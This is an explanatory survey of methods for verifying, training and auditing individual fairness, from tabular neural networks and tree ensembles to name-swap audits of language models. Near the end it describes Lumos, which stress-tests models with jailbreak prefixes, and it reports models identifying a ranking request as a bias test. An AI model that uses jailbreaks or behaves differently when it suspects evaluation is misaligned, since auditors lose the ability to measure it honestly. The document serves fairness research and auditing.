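On German Credit, their method reduced the share of decisions that flipped when the protected attribute changed to 0.09%, compared with 0.68% to 1.56% for four other methods. Its accuracy was only 72%, and always predicting a good loan would give 70%, so the model may have had few decisions to flip. When the researchers let all attributes change, the share rose from 0.11% to 0.36%, but this increase was smaller than the variation between runs, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the choice of roles matters on this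 data set.

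## Checking a trained model and training a fair one

Once someone has fixed the tolerances and the role of each attribute, whether a model is ε-fair has a definite answer, but finding it is hard because there are so many possible inputs. Kim and colleagues put the number at over 435 trillion for one small network trained on German Credit, which is too many to try one by one.

Testing tools run the model on a large selection of inputs and report the violating pairs they find. If they find none, the model may still have some. Verification tools either produce a violating pair or prove that none exists, unless they run out of time. Some newer tools also estimate what share of all inputs belongs to a violating pair. This is useful because nearly all trained models have at least one such pair.

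### Joining two copies of the model

As described earlier, verification tools usually join two copies of the model. They then ask a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, to make the copies disagree. For the lender with a cut-off of 50, the formula has two incomes, i and i′, and two groups, g and g′:

- both incomes lie between 0 and 100
- |i − i′| ≤ 5
- g ≠ g′
- one income is at least 50 and the other is below 50

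The solver might return incomes of 52 and 48, which are a violating pair. At zero tolerance, the second line becomes i = i′, and no income can be both at least 50 and below 50. The solver then finds, without trying any incomes, that the formula has no solution, which proves that the lender passes the attribute-swap test.

For a neural network, the formula must also include the network's arithmetic. Each neuron in these studies' networks adds up weighted inputs and replaces any negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. The solver may have to consider two cases for each neuron, one where the total is positive and one where it isn't. Two copies of a 50-neuron network contain 100 neurons, so there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10³⁰. Solvers can rule out most of them early, but the work still grows very quickly with the size of the network.

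*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) combines the two copies into one larger network. All weights between the copies are zero, so neither copy affects the other. A final layer computes the difference between the two outcomes, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Any tool that can check a single network can then search for an output above 0. Kim and colleagues tried a similar construction with α,β-CROWN, a leading tool for checking robustness, and it found violating pairs within seconds. But it stopped at the first one, so it didn't measure how common they were.

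### A hiring network with 60 possible applicants

Kim and colleagues' own tool, FairQuant, works with ranges of inputs. They illustrate it with the small hiring network described earlier, whose inputs are an interview score s from 1 to 5, sex g (0 for women, 1 for men) and years of experience e from 0 to 5. It has two neurons:

h₁ = 2s + 0.5g + 1.2e

h₂ = −0.2s + 0.7g + 0.4e

After replacing negative values with zero, the network computes 0.2h₁ − h₂ and gives a positive decision if the result is above 0. A woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience gets 0.2 × 5.6 − 1.0 = 0.12, a positive decision. A man with the same score and experience gets 0.2 × 6.1 − 1.7 = −0.48, a negative decision.

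Interval analysis calculates the range of outputs for a set of applicants at once. Across all women, h₁ lies between 2 and 16, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1.8 after the replacement. Combining the extremes gives outputs from 0.2 × 2 − 1.8 = −1.4 to 0.2 × 16 − 0 = 3.2. This range is sure to contain every real output but is much too wide, because the real outputs run only from −0.2 to 2.52. An output of −1.4 would require a woman to have both no experience (for the lowest h₁) and five years of it (for the highest h₂). FairQuant avoids most of this error by tracking how each neuron depends on score and experience. Its range is −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men.

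If both ranges were above 0, or both below, every woman would get the same decision as her male counterpart. If one range were above 0 and the other below, every pair would violate the condition. Here both ranges include 0, so FairQuant splits the applicants into smaller sets and repeats the check on each. It splits on the interview score because it estimates that the score can change the output more than experience.

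For scores of 4 and 5, the outputs are at least 1.49 for women and 1.0 for men. All 12 of these pairs, 40% of the 30, are fair. A score of 3 adds six more fair pairs. Scores of 1 and 2 remain undecided and need further splitting.

We can check the remaining 12 pairs by hand. Six of them violate the condition, and in each the woman gets a positive decision and the man a negative one. Four of these pairs have a score of 1 and up to three years of experience, and two have a score of 2 and four or five years. The network is therefore fair for 80% of the pairs. In one of the six, the man's output is exactly 0. FairQuant only classifies ranges that are strictly above or below 0, so it would never settle this pair.

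FairQuant checks only attribute swaps. If the score and the experience may each also differ by up to 1, the number of applicants with a violating partner rises from 12 to 23 out of 60. One of the 11 additional applicants is a woman with a score of 3 and five years of experience. She gets a positive decision, while a man with a score of 2 and the same experience gets a negative one.

### Fairify

Biswas and Rajan designed a tool, Fairify, to make the two-copy formula small enough to solve. Fairify divides the input domain into parts, for example 201 for German Credit and 16,000 for Adult. Within one part, many neurons can never have a positive total, so Fairify can remove them without changing any output. If the solver still has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify also removes neurons that stayed at zero in 1,000 simulated runs. This second step may change the network slightly, so the result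 applies to the reduced network, which the developer could use in place of the original.

Biswas and Rajan tested Fairify on 25 networks with up to about 300 neurons, trained on Bank Marketing, German Credit and Adult. At zero tolerance, it decided 19 of them within 30 minutes each. The solver alone decided only one, with 30 hours for each network. With an hour for each of the remaining six, Fairify decided three more. All 22 decided networks had violations.

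These numbers partly reflect how much easier it is to find a violation than to prove fairness. For one Adult network, Fairify checked only 15 of the 16,000 parts in half an hour, but it found violations in four of them, and a single violation is enough to show that the network is unfair. Proving it fair would have required checking all 16,000.

Fairify's formula also accepts a positive tolerance. Biswas and Rajan ran two sets of queries that allowed one more attribute to differ, with an hour for each network. Fairify decided 21 of the 25 networks in one set and 22 in the other, and again found a violation in every network it decided. But some of these queries put no limit on how far that attribute may differ, so the results are little evidence about small tolerances such as five years of age.

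### Counting fair inputs

Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant on the same 25 networks and on seven others they had trained on COMPAS. It found violations in all 32 and took less than 40 seconds for 27 of them. The longest run took about eight minutes.

| Data set | Networks | Share of inputs proved fair |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 8 | 84% to 96% |
| German Credit | 5 | 33% to 99.8% |
| Adult | 12 | 19% to 91% |
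| COMPAS | 7 | 97% to 98% |

Outside COMPAS, the rest of the inputs are undecided, so they may be fair or unfair. After 15 splits, FairQuant starts looking for violating pairs at random, and if it finds one, it leaves that whole part of the domain undecided. For the Adult network at the bottom of the range, it proved 19% of inputs fair and almost none unfair, so the true share of fair inputs could be anywhere from 19% to nearly 100%.

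Even so, the shares are more informative than a simple verdict. In one German Credit network, Fairify found violations in 194 of 201 parts, while FairQuant proved 58% of the network's inputs fair. Both results can hold because Fairify marks a whole part as violating if it finds a single violating pair, and each part contains about two trillion inputs on average.

A high share of inputs proved fair can also be misleading. The two German Credit networks with shares over 99% are 71% and 69% accurate, while always predicting a good loan would be right about 70% of the time. These networks may look fair mainly because they give nearly everyone the same answer.

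FairQuant finished the largest COMPAS network, which has 10,000 neurons, in 101 seconds. But in the published figures each violating pair accounts for 0.16% of the COMPAS domain, which implies that the domain contains only about 625 pairs. Running the network on all 1,250 or so inputs would be enough to check them. The difficulty depends on the size of the input domain as well as the number of neurons, so these results don't show that FairQuant can handle a large network with a large input domain.

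A share also counts all violating pairs equally. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* similarly criticises tools like Fairify because they can't distinguish between violations and so don't help developers decide which to fix first.

### Tolerances in tree ensembles

Many practitioners prefer tree ensembles to neural networks for data in tables. The earlier loan model, with its three decision trees, is a tree ensemble. The trees' tests, such as whether income is above 300, divide the input domain into boxes, and everyone in the same box gets the same score.

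BoxQTE, a tool that Zhao and colleagues published in December 2025, uses these boxes to count violations, and can do so with a positive tolerance and a confidence threshold. It finds two boxes with different outcomes, widens one by the tolerance and marks where it overlaps the other. The lender's rule has two boxes, incomes below 50 and incomes of 50 or more. At ε = 5, widening each box in turn marks applicants with incomes from 45 to 55, the 10% who have a violating partner.

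While it is still running, BoxQTE gives upper and lower limits on the share of inputs that are treated fairly. Suppose it has checked 60% of the inputs and found that 5% of all inputs have a violating partner. The share treated fairly is then between 55% and 95%, and the limits get closer to each other as the work continues.

Zhao and colleagues trained ensembles of 50 trees on five data sets and set up 25 checks, 15 of which used a tolerance of a tenth of each numeric attribute's range. BoxQTE found the exact share in all 25, in 131 seconds on average. They also adapted FairQuant's repeated splitting to trees. The best version completed nine checks within ten minutes, and no version completed any of the 15 with a tolerance. With a confidence threshold of 0.7, BoxQTE's average time on those 15 checks fell from about 186 seconds to 129.

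The paper reports fair shares only for zero tolerance, where they range from 92% for age in Bank Marketing to 100% for race and sex in Adult. BoxQTE took less than a tenth of a second for each of the two Adult results, probably because none of the 50 trees split on race or sex. The number of boxes typically grows exponentially with ensemble size, so BoxQTE may not be able to check much larger ensembles.

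### What an hour of testing misses

Zhao and colleagues also compared BoxQTE with four testing tools at zero tolerance. Each testing tool had an hour for each of ten combinations of data set and protected attribute. The best, AFT, found about 41,000 inputs with a violating partner on average, and Themis found 771. BoxQTE needed 50 seconds on average to map all the violations and draw up to a million examples.

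Testing can miss violations that exist. None of the four tools found a violation for race or sex in Adult, and BoxQTE proved that there weren't any. Two of the tools also found nothing for one of the protected attributes in the law school data (the paper labels it race in one table and age in another), but BoxQTE showed that 0.09% of inputs do have a violating partner.

BoxQTE has one advantage in this comparison because it can access the trees, while the testing tools can only submit inputs and observe the outcomes. An outside auditor usually has no access to the trees either.

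### Shares of inputs and shares of people

Both FairQuant and BoxQTE count every combination of attributes equally, even rare or impossible ones. The shares they report can therefore differ greatly from the share of real applicants treated fairly. Kim and colleagues note that their method could weight inputs by how common they are, but someone would have to supply the weights.

On the Adult dataset, with a tolerance of 0.05 on attributes scaled from 0 to 1, Khedr and Shoukry certified fairness around 81% of the records but in only 6% of the parts of the whole input domain. At a tolerance of 0.07, the figures were 100% and 57%. A larger tolerance can't make an unchanged network fair on more inputs, so the two sets of figures probably come from separately trained networks, or some of the checks didn't finish.

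One solution is to certify fairness for one person at a time. Tumlin and colleagues needed less than a second per person to do this for attribute swaps on Adult. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes FairProof, a system that gives each client a certificate with the model's decision and a lower bound on a measure of fairness for that client. A cryptographic proof keeps the model secret. Because FairProof doesn't rely on a reference data set, a dishonest company can't cheat by submitting a forged one. But it issues certificates only once the model is in use, so nobody knows beforehand how fairly the model will treat the next client.

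Tools that verify group criteria always need an assumption about who applies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes one approach that draws samples from a model of the population and gives guarantees that hold with high probability. Another approach, from 2025, repeatedly splits the input domain to narrow down the probabilities.

### Penalties during training

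A failed check doesn't make the model any fairer. One remedy is to penalise unequal treatment during training. Khedr and Shoukry train networks to minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × D

where D is an upper limit on how far the scores of two similar people can differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They calculate D from the joined copies of the network. These are their results when numeric attributes may differ within a tolerance:

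| Data set | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Certified without penalty | Certified with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6% | 82.3% | 6% | 100% |
| German Credit | 75.3% | 73.0% | 9% | 95% |
| COMPAS | 68.3% | 65.1% | 47% | 100% |
| Law School | 87.6% | 79.9% | 7% | 52% |

The certified figures are shares of the input domain's parts, with one part for each combination of categories such as occupation and sex.

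By the chain argument, the Adult network with a 100% certification rate can't use age or working hours, so it must base its decisions entirely on categorical features. Losing the numerical features lowered its accuracy by only about two percentage points.

The form of the penalty may encourage this. Khedr and Shoukry's printed formula for D replaces the largest difference between two similar people with the largest difference between any two people. That is a valid upper limit, but it penalises the network for distinguishing between applicants at all. On German Credit, a weight of 0.01 gave 73% accuracy. At a weight of 0.05, every part was certified fair but accuracy fell to 66%, which is below the accuracy of predicting a good loan for everyone in the full data set.

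Because a network can become fair by giving everyone the same answer, Khedr and Shoukry also report the share of positive decisions, which fell from 21.5% to 9.1% in the Law School data. They did not measure how the penalty affects group fairness. A drop this large could widen or narrow the gap between two groups, depending on who loses the positive decisions.

### Similar representations and a fair start

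Another approach changes how the network represents people. LCIFR, which Ruoss and colleagues introduced in 2020, first trains an encoder network to turn each person's attributes into a new set of numbers that places similar people close together. It then trains a classifier to give the same outcome to everyone within a small distance of a given point. If both steps succeed for an applicant, everyone similar to that applicant gets the same decision. This guarantee covers one applicant at a time, so it doesn't rule out violations for other applicants.

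Zhang and Sun try to guarantee fairness for all inputs, but only under attribute swaps. Their method starts with a network that is already fair and then trains it in a way that should keep it fair. A network whose weights are all close to zero gives nearly everyone the same output, so Fairify can easily prove it fair. Fairify proved six untrained networks fair, taking 2 to 38 minutes for each. The one for Adult was 75% accurate, about as good as always predicting a low income.

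During training, the method randomly replaces some people's protected attribute with another value. The idea comes from surveys on sensitive topics, in which chance decides whether a respondent answers truthfully. If the training program changes the recorded sex half the time, the record contains no information about a person's real sex, so the network can't learn anything from it. Zhang and Sun calculate how often to replace the attribute so that, on average, training doesn't make the network react to it.

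They compared their method with LCIFR, ordinary training and two other methods, on nine combinations of data set and protected attribute. U-DIF adds a fairness penalty to the training objective, and MILP is the method of Benussi and colleagues, which limits how far scores can differ. Averaging the nine results gives:

| Method | Accuracy | People whose outcome survives a swap | Lowest of the nine |
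|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.8% | 81.0% | 25.6% |
| LCIFR | 79.9% | 94.5% | 51.1% |
| MILP | 75.3% | 94.2% | 83.5% |
| U-DIF | 76.2% | 98.9% | 90.4% |
| Zhang and Sun | 80.2% | 100% | 100% |

Their method lost less than 0.7 points of accuracy on average, with most of the loss on COMPAS, where accuracy fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. It was also about four times as fast as LCIFR, taking 122 seconds for 100 passes through the Adult data.

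The guarantee is weaker than the title *Correct-By-Construction* suggests. Under the main theorem, the network is "expected to be" fair after each training step, because the effects of the protected attribute cancel out on average. In an actual run they may not cancel exactly, and a larger sample only makes big deviations less likely. Running Fairify on the finished networks could have shown whether they were fair, but Zhang and Sun consider that step unnecessary. The 100% in the table comes from swapping the protected attribute of people in the test data, which doesn't cover the whole input domain.

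The comparison also omits the simplest alternative, leaving out the protected attribute. A network that never receives a person's sex always passes the attribute-swap test and needs no special training. Unless the new method is more accurate than such a network, it is hard to see what the extra effort achieves.

Zhang and Sun don't measure parity or error rates by group either, and regard group fairness as a separate problem. One of their findings suggests that group error rates would be worth checking. On Adult, they looked at 98 people whom their network misclassified and other methods classified correctly. All 98 had high incomes, and the network predicted low ones. A lender's model that made the same kind of error would turn away people who would have repaid, and if most of them came from one group, the two groups' true positive rates would diverge.

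### Repairing a finished network

Retraining may be impossible if a company bought its model or no longer has the training data. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a tool that instead adjusts an existing network around a chosen set of people. For each chosen person, ProF uses interval analysis to find the range of values that any similar person could produce just before the network's last layer. It first adjusts the earlier layers to narrow these ranges. Then a solver looks for changes to the last layer that give everyone similar to a chosen person the same outcome.

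The guarantee covers only the chosen people and those similar to them, but the repair also helped others. On four data sets, the average relative improvement in fairness was 96% for all the people in the data and 93% for the whole input space. The best earlier repair method achieved 71% and 73%. With a positive tolerance, the improvement was still around 90%.

A positive tolerance limits which people a developer can choose for a repair. Suppose the lender asks for a repair around two applicants, with incomes of 44 and 52, at ε = 5. Someone with an income of 48 is similar to both, so the repaired model must give all three the same decision. With enough applicants on the list, the chain argument applies, and the only possible repair is a model that ignores income.

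## Testing language models with small changes to a text

The tools for trees and small networks need inputs with separate columns, so that a program can change one entry and keep the others within a tolerance. A CV, a loan letter or a message to a chatbot has no columns, and the applicant's sex may show in a first name, a pronoun or the name of a girls' school. Text also has no unit for the tolerance, since the difference between "managed a small team" and "supervised four colleagues" can't be given as a figure the way a difference of 4 thousand between two incomes can.

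The outcome is also harder to determine. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same letter can get different answers on two runs. If the model approves an applicant with probability 0.9, two runs on identical text disagree 18% of the time. Auditors can remove most of this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, or take a majority vote over several runs.

Open-ended answers rarely match word for word, so "the same outcome" needs a looser definition. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) requires similar behaviour on the task whichever group the prompt mentions. Its proxy for behaviour is the score from a reward model, which rates the quality of an answer as a single number. This could miss stereotypes, because good advice to Mary on becoming a nurse and equally good advice to John on becoming a doctor may earn the same score.

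### Substitutes for columns and tolerances

Most auditors swap names, which is the closest thing to an attribute-swap test. They assume that the model associates the name with a group and that the name conveys nothing else. But names also suggest social class, and Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) acknowledge in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that their own audit can't separate class from race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways, and the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue.

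Testers can use a small rewording to represent a small difference in the non-protected attributes, assuming that it leaves everything relevant unchanged. But small rewordings can form a chain, such as from "excellent references" to "very good references", then "good references", then "adequate references". A model that is not allowed to change its decision at any of these steps has to ignore how good the references are.

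A third substitute is the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts texts. An auditor can treat two texts as similar if their embeddings are close enough. This assumes that texts with close embeddings are similar in the ways that matter for the decision, which is doubtful for general-purpose embeddings. "Has never missed a payment" and "has missed a payment" differ by one word, but a lender should treat them very differently. A metric learned from human comparisons might do better. Olson and colleagues point out that learning a Mahalanobis distance amounts to learning an embedding in which ordinary distance is the fairness metric. Their experiments didn't involve texts, though, and someone would still have to choose how close is close enough.

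### A hiring audit of fourteen models

Many of these audits study hiring. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The models ran at temperature zero and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone interview.

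GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave a yes answer for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names, and seven significantly favoured Black names even after correction for testing many models. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but only one of the fourteen models dates from before 2024.

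The same data also show how many individual decisions changed with the name:

| Model | Yes only with white name | Yes only with Black name | Pairs with different decisions | Gap (white minus Black) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 points |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 points |
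| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 points |

GPT-oss-120b had almost no average gap between white-named and Black-named applicants, but it gave different answers to 2,803 pairs of applicants who were identical except for their names. It accepted only about 13% of applicants, so more than four in ten of the white-named applicants it accepted would have been rejected with the Black name. Gemma-4-31B changed the fewest decisions of all fourteen models, but its changes favored one group often enough to produce a statistically significant gap.

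In paired data, the gap cannot exceed the share of changed decisions, because only changed decisions contribute to it. Among real applicants, CVs differ between groups, so the gap can be larger than that share, as it was for the redlining lender.

### Rewording as a baseline

GPT-oss-120b may not have discriminated in all 2,803 cases. Every pair in the race audit combined a white name with a Black one, so the audit didn't measure how often the model would have changed its answer between two white names. Other factors clearly had a strong influence on the model, since it answered yes 13% of the time in the race audit but 45% of the time in a gender audit with the same prompt and postings.

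Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured this kind of instability. They gave the model DeepSeek-R1 919 medical exam questions about patients and swapped the patient's gender, which changed 14.9% of the answers. Then they kept the gender and reworded one sentence, which changed 14.1%, a difference of about seven answers. Without this comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like strong evidence of gender bias.

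The rewording has to change about as much of the text as the swap does. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of altered text from 5% to 60%, the share of cases in which Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about whether a patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14%. A name swap alters only a few words, so comparing it with a heavily rewritten text could hide a real effect.

Researchers repeated an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to gender and writing style in 100 patient descriptions, this time using matched rewording as the baseline. Only five of 120 tests on two Llama models were significant, and all five concerned colourful language, not gender. Variation between repeated runs of the same prompt was a much weaker baseline. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than this variation, but 12 of those 14 had effects no larger than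 those of rewording.

The method can detect bias. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40% on average. Because the model usually gave one answer a very high probability, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. A test that compares outcomes, as ε-fairness does, would barely detect this shift in the odds.

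Yang and colleagues warn that a null result doesn't prove there is no bias. A rewording may accidentally change the meaning, which raises the baseline and makes real effects harder to detect. Their medical data sets were also small.

The baseline is also open to an objection of principle. If an applicant gets a rejection as Jamal and an interview as Greg, it is little comfort that a different adjective might have had the same effect. The pair violates the strict definition whatever the baseline. The baseline only helps show whether the model reacts to names more than to irrelevant details in general. A model that changes its decisions after harmless rewording also lacks the robustness to small changes that ε-fairness requires.

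### What 6% and 8% would show

Suppose an auditor rewords one set of CVs and swaps the names in another set of the same size. Rewording changes 6% of the decisions and the name swap changes 8%. Whether the two points mean anything depends on the number of CVs:

| CVs in each set | Changed by rewording | Changed by name swap | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 40 | −1.2 to 5.2 points |
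| 1,000 | 60 | 80 | −0.2 to 4.2 points |
| 2,000 | 120 | 160 | 0.4 to 3.6 points |
| 5,000 | 300 | 400 | 1.0 to 3.0 points |

With 500 or 1,000 CVs in each set, the difference could easily be due to chance. It becomes statistically significant at about 1,250. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size needs about 2,550. Using the same CVs for both tests can greatly reduce the number needed, because borderline applicants tend to be sensitive to any change. If 4% of the CVs get a different decision in both tests, about 570 CVs are enough for significance.

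Even with 5,000 CVs, the auditor can conclude only that swapping names changes more decisions than rewording does. To find out who loses, the auditor must check the direction of the changes. Suppose the auditor replaces white names with Black names on 1,000 CVs, and 80 decisions change. If 40 applicants lose an interview and 40 gain one, the average gap is zero. If 55 lose and 25 gain, the gap is 3 percentage points, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in a thousand audits. So 1,000 CVs can be enough to establish a disadvantage for Black names, even though the totals of 60 and 80 are inconclusive.

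An even split is harder to interpret because it could result from random instability or from a model that prefers white names for some jobs and Black names for others. Comparing the direction job by job could separate the two explanations, if there are enough CVs for each job.

Valério and colleagues report separate rates for positive decisions that turn negative and negative decisions that turn positive. The two rates need careful comparison because their denominators differ. If the model originally accepts 300 of the 1,000 applicants, 40 who lose their acceptance are 13% of those accepted, while 40 who gain one are 6% of those refused, even though no group is worse off on average.

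### Newer models and the design of the audit

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models in 2026: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and the open-weight models Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. They used 12 profiles for each of hiring, lending and medical triage, and paired every profile with 40 names signalling race and gender. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates at a time. The study used 40,726 requests in total.

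None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the rate of yes decisions was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black names than for white names, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +0.2. Ratings were slightly higher for Black names, by 0.047 points on the five-point scale. These are averages, so individual decisions could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out. Vohra and Ravikiran also caution that 12 profiles per field are few, and that their rankings in lending and triage weren't precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study had reported.

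After ranking four applications that were identical except for the names, the models were asked an open question about the purpose of the request, and they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They gave all four candidates the same rank every time, but they also did this when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the equal ranks were not necessarily a response to a suspected bias test. When the qualifications varied as well as the names, only 2% of the open answers mentioned a fairness test, so Vohra and Ravikiran relied on these rankings.

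Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest effect of race on the same rankings, but the data were too imprecise to show that order had a larger effect than race. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

### Adding a real company to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that a model can pass a simple audit and fail a more realistic one. They used real IT CVs with names that signalled race and gender, and every prompt told the model not to discriminate. In the simple version, the race and gender gaps were close to zero. The more realistic version added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

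GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all accepted Black applicants more often than white ones, by 6 to 9 percentage points, when given details about Meta. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants and women. The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, which suggests that those phrases don't explain the result.

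Asking the larger models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning didn't help identify the cause. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning didn't mention race or gender for any of them.

These results limit what an employer can conclude from Vohra and Ravikiran's null findings, because those came from minimal prompts, with reasoning switched off where possible. But the two studies also tested different models, so the newer ones might pass even with company details added. An employer can check its own system by running the audit with the exact prompt it uses.

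### Chatbots that know the user's name

Some chatbots store the user's name, which may lead them to treat users differently. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether the name affected the answers of six OpenAI models. They replayed the first message of real ChatGPT conversations under different names, covering two genders and four racial groups. Another language model compared the answers and looked for harmful stereotypes.

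One user asked for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering projects varied with the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request, the mix no longer varied with the name, so here too a trivial rewording affected the response as much as the name did.

To allow for random variation, Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. If John gets engineering and Mary gets education in 12% of comparisons, and the opposite happens in 10%, the net rate is 2%. As with an average gap, real effects in opposite directions cancel out in this figure.

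Net harmful gender stereotypes occurred in fewer than 0.1% of comparisons on random English prompts. They were most common in open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded 2% and the other models stayed below 1%. Answer quality didn't differ significantly between groups. The figures for race are less reliable, because the comparing model's ratings matched human ratings less closely for racial than for gender stereotypes.

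OpenAI describes a narrower version of this test in its system card for GPT-5.6. The user gives a typically male or female name and then makes a request, such as for a fairytale. GPT-4o rates the differences between the answers. The test has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o-mini had shown high rates of bias on them. OpenAI considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary use and therefore divides the result by ten. That may be a fair correction for GPT-4o-mini, but a newer model could show more of its bias on prompts that the test doesn't include.

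### Guarantees for language models

A lender whose model uses tabular data can guarantee that it passes the attribute-swap test by deleting the protected column. Deleting the name from a CV is a weaker safeguard, because other details can reveal the applicant's group. Karvonen and Marks removed names from CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models they tested favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

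Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove information about race and gender inside the model. They found the direction in its internal activations that separates Black from white names, and another for gender, and moved every applicant's representation to the midpoint along each. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in all their tests, including the one with colleges. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it was tested only on particular CVs, so the results don't prove that it will work on others.

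The methods that work on small networks cannot produce a proof for a language model that covers every possible text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and language models are far larger than the networks these methods can handle.

*Lumos* (2025) assembles prefixes at random and puts each one in front of a set of prompts that are identical except for the gender or race of the person they mention. The prefixes mix provocative instructions into a known jailbreak, a text designed to get round a model's safety training. A separate classifier then checks whether the model's answers differ in meaning.

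If 300 random prefixes produce no biased set of answers, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such prefixes would. This result applies only to those prompts, that way of assembling prefixes and the kinds of bias the classifier can recognise. To draw a similar conclusion about a bank's ordinary loan letters, someone would have to take a new sample from the letters the bank actually receives. Even if that sample showed no bias, up to 1% of the letters could get a different answer under another name, while ε-fairness allows none.
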